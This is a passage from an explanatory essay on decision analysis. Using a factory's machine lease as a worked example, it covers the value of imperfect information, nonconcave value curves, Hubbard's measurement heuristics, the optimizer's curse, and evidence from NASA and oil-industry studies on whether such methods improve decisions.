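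In the third row, the range is just as narrow, but the chance of loss has almost doubled because what the factory learned was unfavorable. The lease still makes $80,000 on average. An owner with a risk tolerance of $500,000 would value it at about $66,000 and sign, but a factory that refuses anything with more than a 20% chance of loss would now decline.

A study of output lowers the chance that the factory signs a lease that then loses money, because the factory will decline the lease after the worst findings. If the study halves the range for output, that chance falls from 14.1% to about 10%. The lease's own chance of loss, averaged over everything the study might find, is still 14.1%, so an analyst who promises that research will "reduce the risk" of the lease is promising too much.

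Narrowing the range for a different input can reduce the chance of loss without being worth much. If the range for maintenance savings halves around the same midpoint, to $12.50–$17.50 a unit, the chance of loss falls to 12.2%. But a study that halves this range is worth only about $22, compared with $3,060 for one that halves the range for output.

### Calculating the value of an imperfect measurement

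These values come from a formula for choices between two options with normally distributed inputs. Robert Schlaifer worked out the risk-neutral version in 1959, and *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem* (Bickel, 2008) extends it to decision makers with exponential utility.

The formula depends on how far the midpoint might move. Before a study, nobody knows where the new midpoint for output will be, but the possible midpoints must average 25,000, or the original estimate was biased. The original variance also splits into two parts: the variance of the new midpoint and the variance that remains after the study. If the study halves the range, the standard deviation of output falls from 6,079 to 3,040 units. The new midpoint therefore has a standard deviation of

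√(6,079² − 3,040²) = 5,265 units

A risk-neutral factory signs if the new midpoint is above 16,667 and declines if it is below. The uncertainty that remains doesn't affect that choice, so the study is worth as much as perfect information about a quantity with a standard deviation of 5,265. The break-even point is 8,333 ÷ 5,265 = 1.58 of these standard deviations below the mean, so the earlier formula for learning output exactly, now with h = 0.114 and p = 0.057, gives

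24 × 5,265 × (0.114 − 1.58 × 0.057) = $3,060

(The inputs shown are rounded.) In general, if a study narrows the range by a fraction f, the new midpoint's standard deviation is the original one multiplied by

ρ = √(1 − (1 − f)²)

Bickel's ρ is also the correlation between the study's result and the true value, which is useful when a supplier describes a test's accuracy as a correlation. The table applies the formula to the actual lease and to the same lease at a payment of $600,000, where signing and declining are equally good on average.

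| Range for output narrows by | Chance of changing the decision at $400,000 | Value at $400,000 | Value at $600,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.08% | $14 | $25,400 |
| 25% | 1.9% | $670 | $38,500 |
| 50% | 5.7% | $3,060 | $50,400 |
| 75% | 7.8% | $5,000 | $56,400 |
| 100% | 8.5% | $5,700 | $58,200 |

These values are easy to misjudge. Bickel gives the example of an oil company that expects a well to make $10 million, with a standard deviation of $20 million. Perfect information about the well is worth nearly $4 million. A seismic survey whose results have a correlation of 0.5 with the well's true value is worth about $0.8 million to a risk-neutral company, and about $1.3 million to one with a risk tolerance of $100 million. The survey costs $2 million, which is more than it is worth to either company, even though it is much less than the value of perfect information. Assuming that the survey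 is half as good as perfect information would also overestimate its value, at about $2 million.

A survey with a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 narrows the range by only 13%. A survey with a correlation 25% higher would be worth about 80% more, because value rises steeply with correlation at this level. Bickel finds that an imperfect measurement is worth the largest share of the value of perfect information when the decision maker is indifferent between the options. For a risk-neutral decision maker, that share is ρ. Once one option has at least a 73% chance of being better, the share is at most ρ². Halving the range for output corresponds to a ρ² of 75%, but it is worth only 54% of the value of perfect information because signing is already strongly favored.

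### Whether the first reductions are worth most

Hubbard argues that we can often learn a lot from a few observations. Itana (2019), a reading group's report on his book, quotes his slogan: "When you know almost nothing, almost anything will tell you something." This can be a claim about uncertainty or about money, and the two need separate tests.

In ordinary sampling, the first few observations reduce uncertainty more than later ones do. Suppose a single observation is, on its own, as uncertain as the estimator's original range. The first three observations then halve the range, and halving it again takes another 12.

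How much money each stage of narrowing is worth depends on how close the decision is. At a payment of $600,000, the first 10% of narrowing provides 44% of the value of learning output exactly, and the first half provides 87%. Any evidence is useful at that payment because the slightest shift in the midpoint determines the better choice. At the actual payment of $400,000, the first 10% provides only 0.25% of the value. After a study that narrows the range by that much, the new midpoint has a standard deviation of only 2,650 units, so it would have to be more than three standard deviations below 25,000 to change the decision. About three-quarters of the value comes as the narrowing goes from 25% to 75%.

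In 1984, the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed more generally that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information adds nothing to the value of a decision, so the value curve starts flat and must get steeper before it levels off. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) extends the result beyond problems with a finite number of possible states and findings. Roughly, the extension requires that a slight change in beliefs does not make the best choice change abruptly, and that the information does not improve too quickly from nothing.

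The first condition fails when the choices are tied. In one of Chade and Schlee's examples, someone can stake any amount up to $1 on an event with even odds. Without information, every stake is equally good. If information shifts the odds even slightly, the best stake is either the full dollar or nothing, so even a little information has value. The same is true of the lease at $600,000, which is also a tie.

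The second condition often fails when information is measured by the number of observations from a bell curve, because the first observations separate the possibilities so quickly. For this reason, the curves in several well-known economic models don't start flat. But Chade and Schlee's conditions are sufficient, not necessary, and the lease's curve starts flat even when the analyst counts observations, because the factory has only two options and one is well ahead of the other.

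### Why one phone call can be worthless and ten worthwhile

Suppose the sales manager can phone customers about next year's orders. Any one call would narrow the range for output by 10%, and the calls provide independent evidence.

| Calls | Range narrows by | Value | Value minus cost at $100 a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $14 | −$86 |
| 2 | 17% | $210 | $10 |
| 5 | 32% | $1,300 | $800 |
| 10 | 45% | $2,600 | $1,600 |
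| 20 | 58% | $3,800 | $1,800 |

An analyst who values one call at a time would never let the sales manager pick up the phone. This is a weakness in Hubbard's advice to start with just a few observations and then recalculate the value of more. The advice works when the first few observations are informative enough to get past the flat part of the curve, or when the decision is close. Otherwise, the analyst should value a whole batch before rejecting the first call. (Making the calls in turn, and stopping early if the answer becomes obvious, would do slightly better than the table suggests.)

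Chade and Schlee point out that when the value of information starts out flat, demand for it jumps as its price changes. At $300 a call, the sales manager should make no calls. At $250, the manager should make eight. Making just one call is not the best plan at any price.

A call can also be worth making because more evidence will arrive anyway. *Free Information Acquisition* (2023) finds that, unless people start out exactly indifferent, the promise of free information later can lead them to seek more now. If next month's orders will narrow the range before the factory has to sign the lease, one call may add enough information to change the decision.

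The flat start also depends on what counts as a small amount of information. So far, a weak measurement has meant one that is sure to narrow the range, but only slightly. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, measures the amount of information by how far it moves beliefs on average, and assumes that the decision maker gets the most useful information of each amount. The value curve then has no flat start and never gets steeper. If the decision maker gets the least useful information of each amount, the flat start almost always returns.

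A source that provides little information on average may still offer a small chance of learning a lot. Suppose a customer's purchasing director has a one-in-ten chance of knowing enough to halve the range for output, and otherwise knows nothing. Halving the range is worth $3,060, so asking the director is worth a tenth of that, or $306. This is more than 20 times the value of a guaranteed 10% narrowing, even though it provides less information on average when measured by entropy, one of the standard measures Whitmeyer's result covers. The sales manager should therefore ask questions that might change the forecast sharply, such as whether the largest customer is talking to another supplier, before questions that are sure to refine it slightly.

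A similar argument applies when the factory has many machines to choose from. *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* shows that, with many identical alternatives, it is often better to ignore some than to divide the measurement budget equally. The money for ten trials that are too short to change the decision could instead pay for two that are long enough to do so.

### Cheap measurements

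The order book is the obvious place to start because it already exists and gives a lower bound of 9,000 units. The factory needs orders for 7,667 more. The sales manager can list the customers likely to place those orders and ask them first. A very large order from someone already certain to buy would raise the upper end of the range but wouldn't help the factory decide.

Splitting output into parts can also help. According to Itana's report, only 150 of about 7,000 variables in Hubbard's analyses needed splitting, and for about a quarter of those, splitting reduced the uncertainty enough by itself. But part of the reduction may not be real. Suppose the production manager divides her customers into four groups and expects each to buy 3,750 to 8,750 units. If the groups are independent, the range for the total is 20,000 to 30,000 units, half as wide as her original range. If all four rise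 and fall together with the economy, the range is still 15,000 to 35,000. She has made no new observations in either case, so the narrower range depends entirely on the assumption that the groups are independent.

Past output is almost as easy to check. Suppose the factory has records for five years, and nothing suggests that next year will be unusual. Next year's output is then equally likely to rank anywhere among the six years, so it has a one-in-six chance of being the lowest. If the worst of the five years was 18,000 units, the chance that next year's output falls below 16,667 is at most about 17%, and probably much less. The production manager may already have considered those years when she gave her range, in which case the records should change it very little.

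Hubbard's best-known shortcut, the rule of five, applies to random samples. The median of a population has a 93.75% chance of being between the smallest and largest of five random observations. Walker (2023), in *Hubbard’s Rule of Five*, gives the derivation:

1. Each observation has an even chance of being above the median.
2. The chance that all five are above it is 0.5⁵, or 3.125%.
3. The chance that all five are below it is also 3.125%.
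4. In every other case the median is between the extremes, and 100% − 6.25% = 93.75%.

The rule doesn't require a bell curve or any other particular distribution. With eight observations, the smallest and largest enclose the median 99.2% of the time, and the second-smallest and second-largest enclose it 93% of the time. An engineer could visit another factory that uses the machine, pick five shifts at random and work out the labour savings on each. If the savings ran from $1 to $5 a unit, that would be a useful range for the median shift.

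But multiplying the median day's output by the number of working days can give the wrong yearly total. Suppose the production line makes 110 units on four days out of five and breaks down and produces nothing on the fifth. The median day's output is 110 units, which over 250 working days suggests 27,500 units a year. The average is only 88 units a day, so the line actually makes 22,000. If daily output is symmetrically distributed, the median and the average are the same and the rule works for both. Even then, it applies only to the days the engineer could have sampled, and next year's orders may be different. The rule's 93.75% probability also doesn't apply to a single future value. Next year's output has only a 67% chance of falling between the extremes of five comparable past years.

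Some quantities also need far more than five observations. Hubbard says one or two samples are enough to measure a person's cholesterol, and five to 30 are usually enough for customers' opinions of a product. But he says estimates of factory downtime due to accidents may converge slowly. If a machine fails badly once a year, a week without a breakdown is weak evidence of its yearly downtime.

More data won't correct a biased source. In another of Hubbard's examples, a full review of 5,000 time sheets indicates that sales staff spend 34% of their time with customers, but observers who check at 100 random moments find them with customers only 13 times. The random checks give a 90% range of 7.5% to 18.5%. That range is wide, but Hubbard prefers it to the 34% figure because nobody knows how far or in which direction the time sheets are wrong. For the same reason, five shifts chosen at random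 could be better evidence than a year of results selected by the machine's owner.

### How much to spend

Hubbard often aims to spend about 10% of the value of perfect information on a measurement, and sometimes as little as 2%, especially on very large projects. For the factory's output, that comes to about $110 to $570, enough for a few hours of phone calls and a look through old records, but not for a consultant.

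In a lecture on valuing tests, de Neufville sets a higher limit. He rejects a test if it costs more than half the value of perfect information, which here would be $2,850, but says he can't document the rule.

The formula shows what a measurement has to achieve to justify each of these sums.

| Spending on output | Share of the value of perfect information | Narrowing needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
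| $110 | 2% | 15% |
| $570 | 10% | 24% |
| $2,850 | 50% | 48% |

So even Hubbard's smallest budget is too much for a study that narrows the range by only 10%. His guide can also be too strict. If the lease cost $600,000, 10% of the value of learning output would be $5,820. Under the guide, a $15,000 study that halved the range would be rejected, although it would be worth $50,400. A percentage of the value of perfect information doesn't account for how accurate the measurement is, so it can't replace the calculation. It is more useful as a quick limit before anyone has designed a study, and as a way to avoid habitually commissioning a large one first.

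The measurement budget also depends on how accurate the estimators' ranges are. If their 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time, learning output exactly is worth about $39,000 instead of $5,700, and Hubbard's budget of 10% of that value rises from $570 to about $3,900.

Delaying the lease to run a study can cost more than the study. The machine saves the factory an average of about $3,800 a week after the lease payment. If the factory would otherwise start using it at once, a three-week delay in signing loses about $11,500 in savings, which is more than perfect information about all four inputs is worth.

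### When to stop measuring

The best measurement, as Friedli and colleagues put it, is the one with the highest value after subtracting its cost. This gives a rule for stopping that doesn't depend on any particular width for the range:

1. List the measurements the factory could make, including batches and combinations as well as single observations.
2. Estimate how much each would narrow the current ranges, and calculate its value.
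3. Subtract its full cost, including the cost of delay.
4. If the best result is positive, make that measurement, update the ranges and start again.
5. If none is positive, stop and decide.

Hubbard says one or two rounds of measurement are usually enough. The factory's second round depends on what it learns in the first. Suppose the sales manager's calls narrow the range for output by half, and the only measurement left is a one-week trial of the machine, which would cost $1,000 and delay signing by a week.

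If the new range is 20,000 to 30,000 units, the factory should stop measuring. Learning all three savings per unit exactly would be worth $2,070, but the trial would cost $1,000 plus about $3,800 in lost savings, so even a perfectly accurate trial would cost more than it was worth. If the lease's 6.6% chance of loss is within the factory's limits, it can sign right away, even though its range for output is still 10,000 units wide.

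A range of 15,000 to 25,000 units is just as narrow, but it gives the factory a good reason to continue. The factory now needs savings of $20 a unit to break even at the midpoint, so learning the savings exactly is worth about $10,100. A week's delay costs less than before, about $1,500, because the lease now makes only $80,000 a year on average. The trial therefore costs about $2,500 in all and is worthwhile if it narrows the range for total savings per unit by about a quarter.

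## Evidence on whether the method improves decisions

The calculations so far show what the factory should do if its ranges are right. They don't show that companies using the method get better leases. That is hard to test because luck affects the result of a lease much more than analysis does. Suppose the method improved the average result by $10,000 a lease, nearly as much as perfect information is worth here. With a standard deviation of $189,000, a trial would need about 5,600 leases chosen with the method, and as many chosen without it, to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Hubbard and Seiersen (2016), in *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk*, acknowledge that nobody had published a large trial of whole methods in their field.

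Managers' impressions are poor evidence of whether the method improves decisions. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Hubbard warns of an "analysis placebo", in which people who follow a structured process feel more confident even if it makes their judgements worse. In one experiment that Hubbard and Seiersen describe, sports fans who received more information about the teams became more confident in their predictions but hardly more accurate. In another, people trained to detect lies were more confident than untrained people but did worse.

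One proposal is to test the parts of a method separately. Hubbard reports that statistical models clearly outperformed experts in 144 of 150 studies comparing the two. But those models used historical data, while the lease simulation uses experts' estimates. Experiments by Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong are closer to the lease simulation. They asked some people to estimate a quantity directly, such as the number of pairs of men's trousers made in the United States each year, and others to estimate its components. Calculating the answer from the components reduced the error by a factor of as much as 10 or even 100 for the most uncertain quantities, but helped little when people already had a good idea of the answer. The factory's managers probably have a fair idea of their output, so they should expect a smaller gain.

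Even if each part of the method is sound, wrong inputs can produce a bad forecast. Hubbard cites two pieces of evidence about whole organisations, one from NASA and one from the oil industry.

### Space missions

According to Hubbard and Seiersen, NASA's quantitative estimates of cost and schedule had, on average, less than half the error of estimates by scientists and engineers using other methods. Hubbard has said elsewhere that the comparison covered over 100 missions. They cite *An Assessment of the Inherent Optimism in Early Conceptual Designs* (Freaner, Bitten and colleagues, 2008), but that paper doesn't make this comparison. It examines why ten missions cost more than planned. On average, costs grew by 76% over budgets that already included reserves, and schedules grew by 36%. The paper therefore doesn't support the claim, though Hubbard may have had other data from NASA.

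Freaner and colleagues' main example of how a simulation can fail is STEREO, a pair of spacecraft that observe the Sun. In the 1997 concept, each spacecraft weighed 211 kg, and the project expected to spend $299 million, including a reserve. By launch, each weighed 630 kg and the cost was $551 million. The paper's probability curves for the cost of the two designs are so far apart that they never cross. The method was accurate for the design that flew, but that design did not exist when the first budget was set.

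They also tried wider ranges on a design from partway through the project. With the usual allowance for weight, from 10% below plan to 30% above, the simulation gave a 19% chance of a cost above $551 million. With ranges based on how much the ten missions had actually grown, the chance was 42%, so the real cost was much less surprising. But STEREO was one of those ten missions, so this wasn't an independent test.

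Other evidence from the field is discouraging. Jardine's *Parametric Joint Confidence Level Analysis* (2021) lists ten missions and, for each, the cost it was estimated to have a 90% chance of staying within. Five missions cost at least one and a half times that amount, and two of those cost at least double. If the estimates had been calibrated and independent, the chance of five or more overruns of any size would have been about 1 in 600. The list may favour notorious cases, but the selection would have to be severe to explain this result. Whitley's *The Economics of NASA Mission Cost Reserves* finds little evidence that NASA's cost increases are becoming rarer or smaller.

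None of this shows that simulation is worse than the alternatives, which might have missed by more. A fair test would apply simulation and an alternative to the same projects without letting the estimators know the results. In *Blind Validation Study of Parametric Cost Estimation Tool SEER-H*, Friz, Hosder and colleagues had estimators use one cost model on twelve past missions without knowing the actual costs, but there was no second group using ordinary judgement for comparison.

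### Oil companies

For the oil industry, Hubbard and Seiersen cite a 2000 conference paper by Simpson, Lamb and co-authors. The fullest account of what appears to be the same research is Macmillan's doctoral thesis, *Risk, Uncertainty and Investment Decision-Making in the Upstream Oil and Gas Industry* (2000), which Simpson supervised. Macmillan interviewed staff at 27 of the 31 companies operating oil and gas fields in the UK. She scored 20 of the companies on 14 practices, with up to two points for each, and calculated the rank correlation between their scores and seven measures of performance.

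| Measure of performance | Companies with data | Rank correlation with score |
|---|---|---|
| Proved oil and gas reserves | 14 | 0.70 |
| Estimated value of UK assets | 16 | 0.66 |
| Ranking by Prudential Securities | 9 | 0.60 |
| Stock market value | 13 | 0.54 |
| Number of employees | 17 | 0.38 |
| Price-earnings ratio | 13 | 0.30 |
| Return on equity | 17 | 0.25 |

The top four correlations are statistically significant, but company size can explain three of them. Large companies have more reserves, more assets and a higher market value, and they can afford more analysts. Return on equity, which measures profit relative to the owners' investment, has the weakest correlation. Macmillan replies that it reflects decisions made many years ago, before these methods were common. This is reasonable, because a field in this industry can take a decade to start producing. She says the price-earnings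 ratio also reflects those old decisions, but she had earlier described it as a sign of the earnings investors expect in future.

Macmillan's best evidence is the Prudential ranking, which lets her compare small and large companies. But it covers only nine companies, and a correlation of 0.60 among nine is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.9. Even a firm correlation wouldn't establish the cause, because good managers might both adopt these methods and find more oil, or successful companies might have more money to spend on analysis. Macmillan acknowledges that her study can't settle this, but she later writes as if decision analysis had been shown to contribute to performance.

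The study also provides little evidence about the method used for the lease. Fifteen of the 20 companies routinely simulated how much oil a prospect might hold, but none routinely simulated whether it would make money, and only three did so occasionally. The Society of Petroleum Engineers' *Pillars of Industry* likewise criticizes the industry's simulations for focusing on volumes of oil and gas. The high scorers differed from the rest in several practices, such as using decision trees and defining risk consistently, so the correlations can't show which practices helped.

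Success stories are even weaker evidence, because companies have less reason to publicise simulations that misled them. An article published by INFORMS (2009), for example, cites the experience of Shell, Merck and other companies as "a body of evidence" for managing with probabilities.

### Forecasts that nobody checks

There would be better evidence if more modellers tracked the accuracy of their forecasts. In *Modeling without Measurements* (2009), Hubbard and Samuelson reported that modellers rarely calibrate their estimators or compare forecasts with results. Hubbard and Seiersen, writing for INFORMS (2016), made the same complaint and added that modellers don't improve their models when new data arrive. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Hubbard said that the inputs based on judgement tended to be among the most uncertain and important, so the models understate risk in the inputs that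 matter most.

This is a problem for anyone who cites simulation's popularity as evidence that it works. It also limits what the disappointing NASA results can show about Hubbard's version of the method, since we can't infer from the poor forecasts of uncalibrated estimators how calibrated ones would have done. Calibration would not fix everything, because even a careful simulation with ranges of sensible width can still contain two errors.

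### Estimates from people who want the project

People who want a project to go ahead often supply the numbers for it. Freaner and colleagues suggest that competition for funding makes early designs for space missions optimistic, and *Solving for Project Risk Management* (Smart, 2020) calls project managers' extreme optimism one of the chief sources of cost and schedule risk. Transport projects show the same pattern. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared estimated and actual costs for 258 of them. Almost nine in ten cost more than estimated, and the average overrun was 28%.

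Flyvbjerg recommends reference-class forecasting, which starts from the results of similar past projects instead of the details of the new plan. Suppose five machines the factory acquired earlier delivered 105%, 90%, 80%, 70% and 55% of the savings their sponsors had predicted, an average of 80%. Multiplying the savings in every row of the lease simulation by 0.8 reduces average savings to $480,000 and the average net saving to $80,000, and raises the chance of loss from 14% to about 32%.

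Five machines are too few to establish that the ratio is exactly 80%. The analyst could instead draw one of the five ratios at random for each row, which gives a chance of loss of about 37%. That is probably too high, because the estimators' ranges already allow for some of the same variation. The break-even ratio is more useful. The lease saves money on average if the machine delivers more than two-thirds of the predicted savings, and four of the five earlier machines did.

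The correction works only while the sponsors don't adjust to it. A manager who knows that the analyst will take off 20% can cancel the correction by adding 25% to the forecast. It is safer to get the ranges from people who will neither run the new machine nor take credit for it, and to compare their forecasts with the records.

### Why the best of several offers disappoints

The other error occurs even when every estimate is unbiased. If a factory compares several leases and picks the one with the highest estimate, it tends to pick one whose estimate was too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this the optimizer's curse.

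Suppose five suppliers offer different machines, and the factory needs only one. Across many such offers, the true average net saving has a mean of $200,000 and a standard deviation of $60,000. The analyst's estimates are right on average, but their errors have a standard deviation of $80,000, so the estimates have a standard deviation of √(60,000² + 80,000²) = $100,000. The highest of five values from a normal distribution is on average 1.163 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest estimate averages about $316,000.

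Only part of that $116,000 advantage is real. The share of the variation in the estimates that comes from true differences between the machines is

60,000² ÷ (60,000² + 80,000²) = 0.36

so the winner is really worth 200,000 + 0.36 × 116,000, or about $242,000. The factory should expect to be disappointed by roughly $74,000, though nobody exaggerated anything.

| Offers compared | Average winning estimate | Average true value of the winner | Average disappointment |
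|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $0 |
| 2 | $256,400 | $220,300 | $36,100 |
| 5 | $316,300 | $241,900 | $74,400 |
| 10 | $353,900 | $255,400 | $98,500 |

Comparing more offers still helps because the true value of the chosen offer keeps rising, but the error in its forecast grows faster than that value.

The correction is to pull each estimate towards the average for similar leases before choosing:

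corrected estimate = average + share × (estimate − average)

If every estimate is equally reliable, this doesn't change which offer is best, but it can change whether to accept any of them. If leases like these lost $50,000 on average, the best of five would typically appear to gain $66,000 but actually lose $8,000.

The correction can also change the ranking when the estimates differ in reliability. Suppose one offer's estimate is $300,000, based on a brochure, with an error of $120,000, and another's is $260,000, based on a trial, with an error of $30,000. The shares are 0.2 and 0.8, and the corrected estimates are $220,000 and $248,000, so the factory should choose the machine it tried.

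The analyst needs a believable average to pull the estimate towards, and past leases are the obvious source. If the estimator already took past leases into account, correcting again would make the estimate too pessimistic. The $200,000 estimate for the original lease is probably too high if somebody looked at several machines and brought only the most promising one to the analyst.

### When nobody can give a credible probability

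Some critics reject the method entirely. Macmillan quotes the economist George Shackle, who argued that nobody can calculate the result of a choice because it depends on what other people will choose later: "Decision is not, in its ultimate nature, calculation, but origination." The factory's output, for example, depends on choices its customers and competitors haven't made yet.

Hubbard answers that a calibrated person can always state a probability. This is true, but it only partly answers the objection. A production manager with a good record of forecasting monthly output has no record of forecasting, say, whether the government will ban the product. She can give a probability for a ban, but her colleagues have little reason to trust it.

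The factory still has to sign or decline, so it helps to ask how large the probability would have to be to matter. Suppose a ban would stop production for the whole year and lose the full $400,000. If q is its probability, and the existing ranges describe a year without a ban, then

average net saving = 200,000 × (1 − q) − 400,000 × q

which is above zero as long as q is less than one-third. An owner with a risk tolerance of $500,000 should decline once q exceeds about 19%, and a factory that refuses anything with more than a 20% chance of loss should decline at about 7%. Managers who disagree about whether the chance of a ban is 1% or 5% can therefore agree to sign under any of these rules. If they disagree about whether it is 5% or 15%, only the factory with the 20% ceiling has a problem.

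The same approach works for whole models. An analyst can run one model in which orders continue as in recent years and another in which the main market collapses, and see whether the better choice changes. *Six Things You Can Do with a Bad Model* argues that even a model nobody can properly validate has legitimate uses, such as working out what follows from a set of premises. The factory can't use such a model to find out whether the premises are true.

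If the models disagree, changing the contract may be better than arguing over probabilities. For example, the machine's owner might charge $20,000 for the right to return it after six months and stop paying. That right would save $200,000 if a ban came at the start of the year, so a chance of such a ban above 10% would be enough to justify buying it. The right would also help in bad years that nobody thought to model.

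### Checking the lease after a year

The factory can produce some of the missing evidence itself, but only if it prepares before signing. It should keep:

- the four ranges, who gave them, and how the factory will measure each quantity
- the spreadsheet, with the assumptions about shapes and correlations
- the chance of loss, the limits on risk and the reasons for signing
- a simple rival forecast, such as the managers' own estimate of the net saving before they saw the simulation
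- the cost per unit of maintenance, labour and materials with the old process

The last of these is easy to forget, and it can't be replaced later. A saving is the difference between what the factory spends and what it would have spent with the old machine, which nobody can observe once that machine is gone. The analyst will have to adjust even good records for changes in wages and prices.

The net saving after a year is, on its own, only weak evidence of how good the forecast was. An analyst might initially think it equally likely that the estimators were calibrated, which implies a 14% chance of loss, or that they were overconfident and their 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time, which implies a 33% chance. A loss would then raise the probability that they were overconfident from 50% to 70%, while a gain would lower it only to 44%. A loss also wouldn't show that signing was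 a mistake, since the factory knowingly accepted a 14% chance of one.

The four inputs are more informative. If the estimators are calibrated and the inputs are independent, two or more of the true values will fall outside their ranges only 5% of the time. If the ranges contain the true values only 60% of the time, this happens 52% of the time. Two or more misses would therefore raise the chance of overconfidence from 50% to about 91%. The evidence is weaker if the misses were all savings that depended on the same unreliable machine.

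With ten leases, the factory would have 40 ranges to score. If the analyst treated 32 or fewer correct ranges as a warning, they would detect about four in five estimators whose ranges are right 75% of the time, and wrongly flag only 4% of calibrated ones. The analyst should also check whether the actual values that miss the ranges fall above or below them, and whether the simulation came closer than the rival forecast. If it doesn't come closer over many leases, the simulation may be making the factory more confident without making its forecasts more accurate.

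Because the factory signed the leases with the highest estimates, those leases will look worse than forecast on average, even if its estimates for all leases were unbiased. The audit should allow for this before blaming anyone. It should also include leases the factory declined, if another company took the machine and is willing to share its results.

Ten one-year leases could take a decade to complete. Hubbard and Seiersen cite a warning from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein that people learn from experience only when feedback is regular, quick and unambiguous. A yearly figure for net saving is none of these, but labour hours per unit are available after the first month. The factory could also copy the design of the NASA blind test by giving the paperwork for old purchases to estimators who don't know the outcomes. It could then compare the simulation with ordinary judgement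 before the new machine arrives.
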